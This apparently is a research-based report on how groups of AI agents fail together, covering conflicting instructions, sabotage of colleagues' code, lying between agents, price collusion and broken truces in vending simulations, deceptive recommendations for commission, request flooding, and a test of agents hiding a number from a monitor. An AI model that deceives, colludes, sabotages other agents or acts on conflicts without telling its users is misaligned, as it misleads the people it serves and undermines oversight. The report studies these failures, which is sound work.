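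The models often did not follow the operator's instruction. In one test, the operator's instruction came first and another source contradicted it later. Among replies that followed one of the two, the Qwen 3 models followed the operator only 6% to 17% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a hierarchy, followed the operator more often, at 63% and 76%. Counting all replies, including those that followed neither instruction, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the operator only 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

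In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, putting the operator's instruction in the system message even seemed to weaken it. Every model followed it less often there than when the same text came first in a user message, labelled as the operator's. The reason is uncertain because moving the instruction changed both its role and its position relative to the tool descriptions, which are also in the system message.

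The models also rarely mentioned the conflicts. In two-way conflicts, at most 2.92% of the replies that picked a side flagged the disagreement or hedged. Laddha and colleagues searched for typical phrases, so they may have missed warnings that were worded unusually. The scenarios are also short and mostly trivial, and a model may not mention a conflict over something as minor as the name of a data field. Even so, a user whose instruction was not followed would almost never have found out from the reply.

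The silence also occurs in conflicts with more at stake. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) studied disagreements between an agent's saved memory of a user's preferences and a skill file, in which a developer describes how to do a task. There is no agreed ranking between these two sources. In one scenario, the memory gives an old address for installing an application and the skill file gives a new one. In others, one source forbids an action that the other requires.

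Across 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the models did not consistently follow either source, and in 89% of runs the agent disclosed nothing about the contradiction. When an agent acted by calling a tool, it almost never wrote any text with the call. This is partly how tool calls work, but it means the agent acts before giving any warning. An explicit rule that the skill file takes priority helped the two stronger models, though they still broke it in 3% to 10% of cases. The rule made the smallest model worse on two of the four kinds of conflict.

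A model may not have one stable ranking of instructions. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a graph in which an arrow from one instruction to another means that the first takes priority. The arrows can change with context. They can also form a loop in which A takes priority over B, B over C and C over A, so no instruction ranks first when all three conflict. The argument is mainly theoretical, but it is a reason to test three-way conflicts directly rather than infer their results from pairs.

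### Why a ranking cannot settle a dispute between equals

Better training may fix many of these faults, but even perfect compliance with the instruction hierarchy would not have prevented the fight over the backend. The hierarchy only helps an agent choose between conflicting instructions that it has received itself. Each of the three agents had received only one instruction about the programming language, so none of them had a conflict to resolve.

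Telling the agents about one another's instructions is not enough either. Suppose the Go agent leaves a file on the server explaining that its user wants Go. The Rust agent finds the file with a tool, and the hierarchy ranks tool results lowest, below user messages, so the agent keeps using Rust. If the Go agent read a similar file from the Rust agent, it would keep using Go for the same reason. Both agents are correctly putting their own users first, and the more closely they follow the hierarchy, the less reason they have to give way.

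Developers could not fix this by giving messages from other agents higher priority. If each agent put the other's user first, the Rust agent would install Go and the Go agent would install Rust. The higher priority would also let an attacker take over an agent by posing as another one.

In ManyIH-Bench, the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. That works within one prompt because there is only one order. The three agents had separate prompts, and each agent's own instruction might well be the latest in its prompt. A shared clock could provide a common order, but somebody would still have to decide that the newest request should win, and the three users might object. Any rule that settles the dispute needs the backing of someone with authority over all three users.

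Sometimes such a person exists. If one company deployed all three agents, it could write in every system message that the head of engineering chooses the backend's language. The instruction hierarchy would then help, because each agent would rank the company's rule above its own user's request. But the hierarchy can enforce a decision only if a common superior exists and has made one.

### An owner, a lock or a question

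The simplest remedy is to name an owner for the backend before anyone starts an agent. The owner, who is a person or an agent acting on a person's behalf, decides what may happen to the backend. If two users want different languages, the owner chooses one and the other user's agent never starts. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* divides this authority into three powers: changing the goal, stopping the work and accepting the result. In the performance contests, the agents took it upon themselves to change the goal and accept the result.

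The owner's decisions need to be backed by permissions that the other agents cannot change. Otherwise, the Rust agent could use its root access to ignore an owner as easily as it could ignore the Go agent. A title alone is not enough, since in another of Anthropic's experiments, appointing one agent as chief executive through its prompt made little difference to the result.

A lock lets only one agent at a time change a resource while the others wait. It is most useful when agents share a goal. When Anthropic had several Claude agents try to get the Linux kernel to compile, the agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes. They did not disagree about anything, so taking turns would have saved much of the lost work.

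Taking turns would help less with the three languages. The Rust agent could finish its version and release the lock, but the Go agent would then start to replace it, so the conflict would continue in a more orderly way. If the Rust agent never released the lock, the choice of language would depend on which agent had started first. A lock on the backend therefore needs an owner who decides which agent gets it and when the job is finished.

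When nobody foresaw the conflict, the natural choice is to ask a person, but the agent has to ask the right one. If the Rust agent asks its own user whether to continue with Rust, the user will probably say yes. The agent has to mention that two other people have asked for different languages, and it has to ask either all three users or someone who can decide for them. The same applies to the purchasing agent with the blocked order. The head of IT would only confirm the choice of supplier, while a manager above both departments could approve an exception.

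The agent also has to ask early, because many of the agents that called for a person had already sabotaged their colleagues. The silence in WhoWins suggests that smaller models, at least, can't be relied on to raise a conflict at all. A company could instead have software outside the agent decide when to ask. For instance, the software could pause the agent as soon as someone else has replaced its work twice, and send both instructions to the backend's owner. If the second replacement turns out to be a harmless glitch, the pause takes a few minutes of someone's time.

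## False reports and unshared facts between agents

The agents that fought over the backend were wrong about one another's motives. Agents can also be wrong about the world, because another agent told them something false or didn't share what it knew. Anthropic tested both problems in August 2026. In one experiment, agents did badly because they believed too much of what other agents told them. In the other, groups did badly because facts that only one member knew did not change the decision.

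### A scout that lies

In the experiment on false reports, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which route to take. Its only information comes from four scouts, which are scripts rather than AI models. Each scout reports on part of the world, for instance how fast certain routes are, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decisions. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

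When scouts cover some of the same roads, a listener can compare their reports to identify a liar. Suppose scout D reports that the coast road is clear and scout A reports that it is jammed. One of them must be wrong, but the listener can't tell which. If D and scout B later disagree about a tunnel, the simplest explanation is that D is unreliable, because D took part in both disagreements. The listener can then ignore D's reports, even about roads that no other scout covers.

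Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts expose it. The gap between the two policies measures how much a listener can gain by tracking who disagrees with whom.

Newer models closed more of that gap. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Anthropic thinks the weaker models have learned that sources can have their own motives, but apply this only when prompted. This is plausible, since all of these models can easily spot when two reports disagree.

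Mythos 5 would probably do worse against a cleverer liar. The scout lies at the same rate whether or not a colleague can check its report. An agent that wanted to deceive the listener could lie only about roads that no other scout covers, so its reports would never contradict another scout's.

### Facts that only one agent knows

In Anthropic's other experiment, groups of four agents choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, while each fact that favours the right one is known to only one agent. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The agents discuss the choice and then vote.

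Suppose four agents must hire either Ames or Boyd, and every strength counts equally. All four know three strengths of Ames (long experience, good references and an early start date) and one of Boyd (a relevant degree). Each agent also knows one strength of Boyd that the others don't. One knows that Boyd has led a similar project, another that Boyd speaks the main client's language, the third that Boyd knows the company's software and the fourth that Boyd has trained junior staff. Each agent therefore counts three strengths for Ames and two for Boyd, and prefers Ames, even though together they know of five strengths for Boyd.

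One agent sharing its fact does not fix this. If one agent mentions the similar project, its three colleagues count three strengths for each candidate and are undecided. The agent that spoke has learned nothing new, so it still prefers Ames. Every member prefers Boyd only after three agents have shared their facts. But all four agents are likely to open the discussion by saying that they prefer Ames, and then there seems to be little left to discuss.

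Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985, and psychologists have used it ever since to study how groups of people pool information. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one person knew. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. One reason, according to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), is that people tend to bring up facts that support the option they already like.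 In the hiring example, this habit would lead the agents to choose the wrong candidate, because each agent's private fact supports the candidate it does not prefer.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave the same three tasks to people and to GPT-4.1. People chose correctly 60% of the time when they had all the facts and 39% of the time after a discussion in which the facts were split among them. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73% of the time with all the facts, but only 23% of the time after such a discussion. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, mostly from 2025, single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7% accuracy, while groups with the facts split among their members averaged 30.1%.

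These groups could fail because no agent states the decisive facts or because the others disregard them. To test which, Li and colleagues made each agent state all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they were shared. Prompting GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was much less effective, with accuracy reaching 47% on the three original tasks.

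Forced disclosure is easy when each agent holds only a few facts. An agent at a real company may have access to thousands of emails and documents, and it can't recite them all or know which one the other agents are missing. Adding more agents doesn't seem to help either. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

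### Why general suspicion cures one failure and worsens the other

A developer could guard against the lying scout by telling every agent to believe a report only when a second agent confirms it. This would help the listener a great deal, because the other scouts never confirm a lie. The listener would lose only the honest reports about roads that only one scout covers.

The same rule would lead the agents to wrongly hire Ames even if they all shared what they knew, because each of Boyd's four hidden strengths has exactly one source and would be rejected. A milder rule that counts a colleague's unconfirmed fact as a quarter of a strength would also fail, because Boyd's total after full disclosure would be 2 + 3 × ¼ = 2.75, still less than Ames's three. Telling the agents to trust one another would get Boyd hired, but an agent could then decide the matter alone by inventing a few strengths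 for its favourite.

Anthropic says that no single adjustment to how much agents trust each other can fix both failures. Suspicion can spoil a discussion in which agents share their facts, but trust does little to help when they don't. The forced-disclosure results suggest that the failure to share facts is the larger problem.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combines the two problems in one experiment. Five agents each see part of a story in which somebody moves an object from place to place, and together they have enough information to work out where it ends up. Two of them witness the last move. When every agent was honest, most of the other agents settled on the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs. When the researchers had one witness lie, this fell to 14.2%. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok 4.5, with little or no reasoning, so they might do better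 with more reasoning.

The lie did more damage than the loss of a witness. GPT-5.5 groups found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when the witness left without testifying, but in only about 37 when it gave one false testimony before leaving. In the full discussions, the other witness kept telling the truth, but the remaining agents endorsed its account in only 25% of their statements and the liar's in 71%.

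The most harmful lie was an invented extra move at the end of the story, probably because it doesn't have to contradict other reports. If an honest witness correctly reports that the object went into the green box, the liar can still claim that somebody took it out later. Comparing overlapping reports works much less well against such lies.

Yan and colleagues then added three observers, agents with no information of their own, to the discussion. The observers cited both witnesses about as often as the other agents did but rarely endorsed either. With observers present, the group reached a majority for the wrong place 90% less often, but it also reached a majority for the right place less often. The extra caution mostly replaced wrong agreement with no agreement, which is useful if a wrong decision is worse than a delay but doesn't help the group find the object.

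Telling an agent to dissent also has mixed effects. In tests by Li and colleagues, giving one agent in four this instruction raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%, apparently because those agents were already sharing their facts well and the dissenter disrupted this.

A narrower procedure worked better. Li and colleagues had each agent state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 3.7% to 80%, and two Gemini models to over 70%. In the hiring example, an agent asked for a reason against Ames would naturally mention what it alone knows about Boyd. The procedure doesn't require agents to believe more or less of what they hear.

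Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so an agent can evidently get better at rejecting lies without dismissing information that only one source reports. To do both, it has to judge each source separately. Anthropic points to courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and to reputation, which discourages lying by anyone who expects to be believed again. Reputation doesn't deter an agent that appears for only one task.

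### What went wrong in 3,211 discussions

Anthropic built the lie and the hidden facts into its tasks, but Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied discussions in which nobody had planted anything. They did 7,300 runs on problems from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, typically with three, five or seven agents. The agents used open-weight models, some very small. In most of the tasks, they first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and explanations and could revise their own for up to four more rounds. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and language models labelled what had gone wrong in each.

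The labels describe groups that agree too early and then fail to change course. In 60% of the failed discussions, the agents converged on an answer without checking it independently. In 62%, they stuck to a wrong view of the problem after someone offered a correction or an alternative. Errors were most common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. In 95%, the group failed in some way to recover from its mistakes, but this is nearly true by definition, because a group that recovers doesn't end up with a wrong answer.

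Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 discussions that ended well. Faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%, but premature agreement appeared in 71% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. This comparison is not a fair test of whether early agreement makes discussions fail, because the two groups were labelled differently. The prompt used to label the failures was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, whereas the labeller of the successes did not know the outcome.

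A smaller set of 304 discussions avoids this problem. It pairs discussions of the same question, one that reached the right answer and one that didn't, and the labeller did not know the outcomes. The labeller found premature agreement in 134 discussions, about half of which reached the right answer. Agreeing early is bad practice, but it does no harm when the group happens to agree on the right answer.

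The record of each agent's answers is firmer evidence, because reading it requires no judgement about causes. The majority started out wrong in 61% of discussions, and about a third of these groups ended up right. Of the groups whose majority started out right, about nine in ten stayed right. Discussion therefore helped on balance, though much of the gain came from medical questions. On ethics questions it did harm, as 12% of discussions went from right to wrong and only 3% from wrong to right.

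When only a minority of agents had the correct answer, the group usually overrode them. This happened in 13.5% of all discussions, while the group adopted the minority's correct answer in 5.8%. With three agents the figures were 11.4% and 7.9%, and with seven they were 17.7% and 2.5%. The agents' stated confidence was no guide to which of them were right. It rose by 10 points on average in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by under 6 in those that ended with a right one.

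Only 9% of the failed discussions were labeled as involving evidence that agents ignored or did not share. This is weak evidence that agents share facts well, because they often had the same question and the same material, and so had little to withhold. Hidden-profile tests are a better guide to a team like the stock, purchasing and finance agents, where each has information that the others lack.

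Better evidence helped most. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

### Deception that nobody asked for

The scout that lied was a script, and the witness was playing a role. It is harder to find agents that deceive one another on their own, because a false message is often just a mistake. For example, o3 may well have believed that the contact list it invented in the AI Village was real.

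"Of their own accord" also needs qualifying, because most of the evidence about agents deceiving other agents comes from games that reward deception, even if no instruction mentions it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) distinguishes studies that construct an incentive to deceive from studies of agents that misreport their results during ordinary work. The paper itself is about misreporting to users.

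One of the clearest tests of false reporting is a restaurant game in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025). An agent playing a consultant knows which of two restaurants is authentic, and knows that its client, another agent, wants the authentic one. The other restaurant pays the consultant a 20% commission. When the client trusted the consultant fully and both could see their past dealings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the consultant, recommended the wrong restaurant in 85% of trials without any instruction to deceive. Since it knew which restaurant was authentic, these recommendations are unlikely to have been honest mistakes.

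In Pham's other game, an agent had to persuade an evaluator that it was safe to deploy. All four models deceived in every trial, but this is weaker evidence because Pham told the agent in the prompt that insecure code had made it misaligned, and asked it to choose between confessing and deceiving. A model could reasonably read that as a request to play a misaligned agent.

More recent models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which agents run rival vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol persuaded the others to charge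 at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Sol's move looks like deception, but a broken promise is a lie only if the agent already meant to break it when it made the promise. Neither the price alone nor a count of broken deals can establish that intent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, but some of these may have been changes of plan. Opus 5 also invented competing price quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, which a change of plan can't explain, although the victims were suppliers and not rival agents.

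Futurism reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The bad advice is good evidence of deception between agents. The denial is weaker evidence, because an agent that has lost the early part of a long history could sincerely deny what it did.

Nobody told these agents to lie, but they had a strong reason to win. In the version of the test that Andon Labs ran on Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company. The results therefore show what some models do under heavy commercial pressure, but provide little evidence about how agents behave when they share a goal.

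Under this kind of pressure, honesty towards other agents evidently doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels but showed none of the deceptive tactics of its predecessors. It also performed worse in the test. The tactics returned in the next model the company describes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a lower offer from a competitor.

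Some studies count behaviour as deception when it could be an honest change of mind. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5 mini agents competed for resources and announced whom they would attack next. The researchers counted an announcement as false if the agent then did something else. Such mismatches occurred even when the prompt did not permit lying, and became more common when it did. But the situation could change between the announcement and the next turn, so an agent might have meant what it said. The increase when lying was permitted is stronger evidence of deception, because permission to lie gives an honest agent no new reason to change its plans.

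However, permission to lie doesn't necessarily help an agent win. In bidding games, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents deceived even when the rules did not mention deception. Explicit permission made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but did not help it win more of them.

In the fight over the backend, some agents disguised harmful code as a colleague's. That case is closer to ordinary work than any of these games, because no prompt described the other agents as competitors or promised a reward for beating them.

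## Many copies of one model sharing code and a job queue

Copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, and a decision that is sensible for one agent can be disastrous when all of them make it at once. Agents can therefore fail together even when none of them sends a false message or withholds a fact.

Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

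Each agent had an incentive to ask so often. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and a free slot goes to whichever agent asks next. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one switches to 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets 77% of the slots. Once all ten have switched, each is back to a tenth, but the system has to answer 300 requests a second instead of ten, which leaves less bandwidth for the jobs. No agent has an incentive to slow down alone, because one that went back to one request a second would get only about 0.4% of the slots.

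Agents built on different models could also compete by sending requests more often, because they would have the same incentives. But a mixed group would probably include some agents that asked once a minute or waited longer after each refusal, whereas copies of one model are likely to adopt the same strategy at about the same time. A cap on each agent's requests would remove the advantage of asking more often.

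*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents sharing a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20 / total)². When all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 units and the others get 2.8 each. Asking for 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do, but if all five do it, each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units, half of what each would get if they all asked for 4.

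The agents in this test did not all go to that extreme, but they still overloaded the server. Telling them to put avoiding overload ahead of their own work reduced the problem but did not end it. After each round, the agents saw how much the server had cut their requests, but some still refused to ask for less, counting on the others to do so.

### When thinking alike hurts and when it helps

In an early version of a game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time. Agents working on shared code usually create a branch, a separate line of changes with its own name. Eighteen of the 30 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

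Agents that can talk to each other don't necessarily choose different projects. Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. The agents could have discussed who would build what, but more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two copies of a model give the same answer to questions such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, testing 16 models and comparing them with pairs of people. When matching answers earned a reward, the copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%.

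The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way may choose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Matches became rarer when the researchers paired different models or told a model to list many answers and pick one at random.

Similarity is useful when agents need to make the same choice. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated robots that sometimes competed for the same destination. Each robot had its own copy of the same model, and each copy chose which robot should get the destination without communicating with the others. With five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed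 rule that always favoured the lowest-numbered robot.

An agent does best by asking a job queue for a job when the other agents aren't asking. In such situations, a better model can do worse than a weaker one. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side won a point and the others lost one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

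A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than its Flash-Lite rivals. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than their rivals. When all 11 agents ran on Pro, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round. Eleven Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26 each, and 11 agents tossing coins would lose about 0.25.

The researchers' explanation starts with a crowd of weaker agents that slightly favours one side. Each weaker agent picks that side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the other side with probability q. The stronger agents' advantage disappears when their share of the group reaches

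f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

At that share, their pull towards one side equals the crowd's pull towards the other. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which puts the threshold at 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11. A higher q lowers the threshold, so fewer copies are enough to crowd the better side when the model identifies it more reliably.

The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers ran each set-up only one to three times and the lone Pro agent's advantage was smaller than its standard error. The loss with six Pro agents is easier to believe, but it would also occur if the Pro agents shared a habit unrelated to the crowd, since six agents who choose the same side are always a majority of 11. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, partly because the agents seldom used the number to choose.

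Using a mix of models instead of copies of one does not always reduce coordination failures. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, a 2026 study of seven small models competing for a shared resource, found that diversity made overload worse when the resource was scarce. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current agents.

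### How much five opinions are worth

People often give several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94.

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. But if the agents all err on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and four of the five agents add nothing. If they always give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, the majority is right 87% of the time. Fifteen independent agents would reach 99.6%, while 15 that err on the same questions would stay at 80%.

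Shared errors also make agreement misleading. Suppose all five agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, that answer is right 99.9% of the time. If they always err together, it is no more reliable than one agent's answer, although it looks much more convincing. Sharing more facts would have helped in the hidden-profile discussions, but it may not help here, because the agents may already have the same facts and make the same mistake with them.

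Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This is partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally, but many of the errors would have cancelled out if they had been independent.

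A vote also cannot produce an answer that none of the voters gave. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 language models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could get more than 94.8% right. A standard statistical model, based on how often pairs of language models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. This suggests that testing models in pairs can understate how often a whole group will all fail together, though 17 problems is a small sample.

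Averaging forecasts has the same weakness. If three forecasters' errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging leaves (1 + 2ρ)/3 of that variance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging three forecasts would leave 85% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, but only 47% at 0.2.

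As models become more accurate, their remaining errors may be harder to catch by asking another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong.

### Up to 80 agents build a game

Software development tests whether agents can fit their work together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

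Agents submitted their work through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the main version of a program. If two agents rewrite the same lines, their requests conflict, and somebody has to reconcile them before both can be merged. The share of requests that a group merges is therefore a rough measure of how well its members' changes fit together.

Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their agents often worked on the same files, made conflicting changes and then abandoned the requests.

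Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because their agents hardly touched one another's files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. An agent's score is the average fraction of its files that other agents wrote, with each file weighted by the fraction the agent wrote itself. An agent that works only on its own files scores zero, while one that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

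Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though the scores were low for every model. This is probably the experiment's most encouraging result, because Sonnet 5 didn't have to avoid shared work to prevent conflicts.

Keeping to separate files can be reasonable. Human programmers often divide a program this way so that they don't have to discuss every change. But a high merge rate doesn't show that the parts of the game work together. Two agents could write incompatible combat systems in separate files and merge both without a conflict.

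The games don't show which approach was better, because they were all bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination would not fix.

Organising the agents through their prompts made little difference. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third appointed a chief executive to assign work. The chief executive may have added little because it used the same model as the other agents and had the same poor taste in games.

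### Forty-five agents search for software flaws

Large groups can do much better when one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview and 41 with Opus 4.8.

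The 45 agents started with the same prompt, but they built tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaws. They also depended little on one another, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file doesn't stop another from finding a flaw in a different file. In programming, by contrast, changing a shared function can break everything that uses it.

Anthropic also ran separate Mythos Preview agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code. They found only 21 flaws and used 6.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), or about 310,000 per flaw. The group used 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw.

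Even this comparison favours the group, because its members could search anywhere. Anthropic had told the separate agents to concentrate on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group may therefore have done better because it could search easier places, rather than because its members talked to one another. A fairer test would give 45 separate agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens, but no forum.

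The two methods had only 12 flaws in common. The separate agents found nine that the group missed, even though the group used four times as many tokens. Using both methods is probably the best way to find as many flaws as possible, since agents with assigned places to search will look at code that a group would skip for something easier.

### Group failures in 15 settings

The shared server was one of 15 settings in Huang and colleagues' March 2026 study of risks that emerge when agents interact. Most of the settings concern groups that fail at their own task, but a few concern coordination against outsiders, such as sellers keeping prices high. The table gives the frequencies for some of the settings.

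| Setting | Outcome counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents choose among three jobs, some of them poorly rewarded | At least one job remains unclaimed | 9 of 18 runs |
| An agent with a map tells another what each location is worth | It reports false values | 8 of 8 |
| Agents assess a false news story | The summarising agent calls it true | 6 of 10 |
| Agents plan a treatment after a senior doctor agent gives bad advice | The final plan follows the bad advice | 0 of 10, or 10 of 10 if the prompt stresses the doctor's experience |
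| A trading team has orders to hold a stock that then collapses | The team sells late or never | 11 of 12 |
| A team receives an ambiguous request | The first agent guesses instead of asking | 12 of 12 |
| Two agents try to get a secret number past a monitor | They succeed | 0 of 10 |

The unclaimed jobs resemble the crowded queue. Each agent could tell that the project would fail unless one of them took the unattractive job, but each left it to the others. Stating in the prompt that an unclaimed job meant failure seemed to help. With the same rewards, three of six runs failed without this warning and one of six failed with it. When two of the three jobs had very low rewards, all three runs failed despite the warning.

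The ambiguous requests are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its model does alone. One user asked for a trip to Springfield, a name that many American cities share. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received this request and three others directly, but never when it was the first agent in a team and had to plan for the others. The role seems to have made it concentrate on writing instructions for the other agents.

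The news result is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that the summarising agent followed a mistaken majority. In four of the six runs with a wrong verdict, more agents had called the story fake than true, so the summarising agent was not following the majority. The false story's prominent sources and large audience may have swayed it instead.

Most of these frequencies come from three to ten runs per condition, so they are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does. The models that Huang and colleagues name, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old. Small samples and old models also weaken the reassuring results. The agents that failed to pass on the secret number all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four.

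## Five ways to organise a team, compared on the same tasks

Crowded queues and conflicting code changes raise the question of whether to use a team at all. The Berkeley researchers saw no significant gain from splitting maths problems among three agents running the older GPT-4, but they were mainly studying how teams fail. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared teams with single agents directly, giving the same tasks, tools and prompts to one agent and to four kinds of team.

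The paper's first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement and one benchmark. The latest version covers 260 and adds two benchmarks. The results about where teams help have held up, but the formula for predicting them now fits less well. The paper's most striking figure also means less than it seems to.

### The five arrangements

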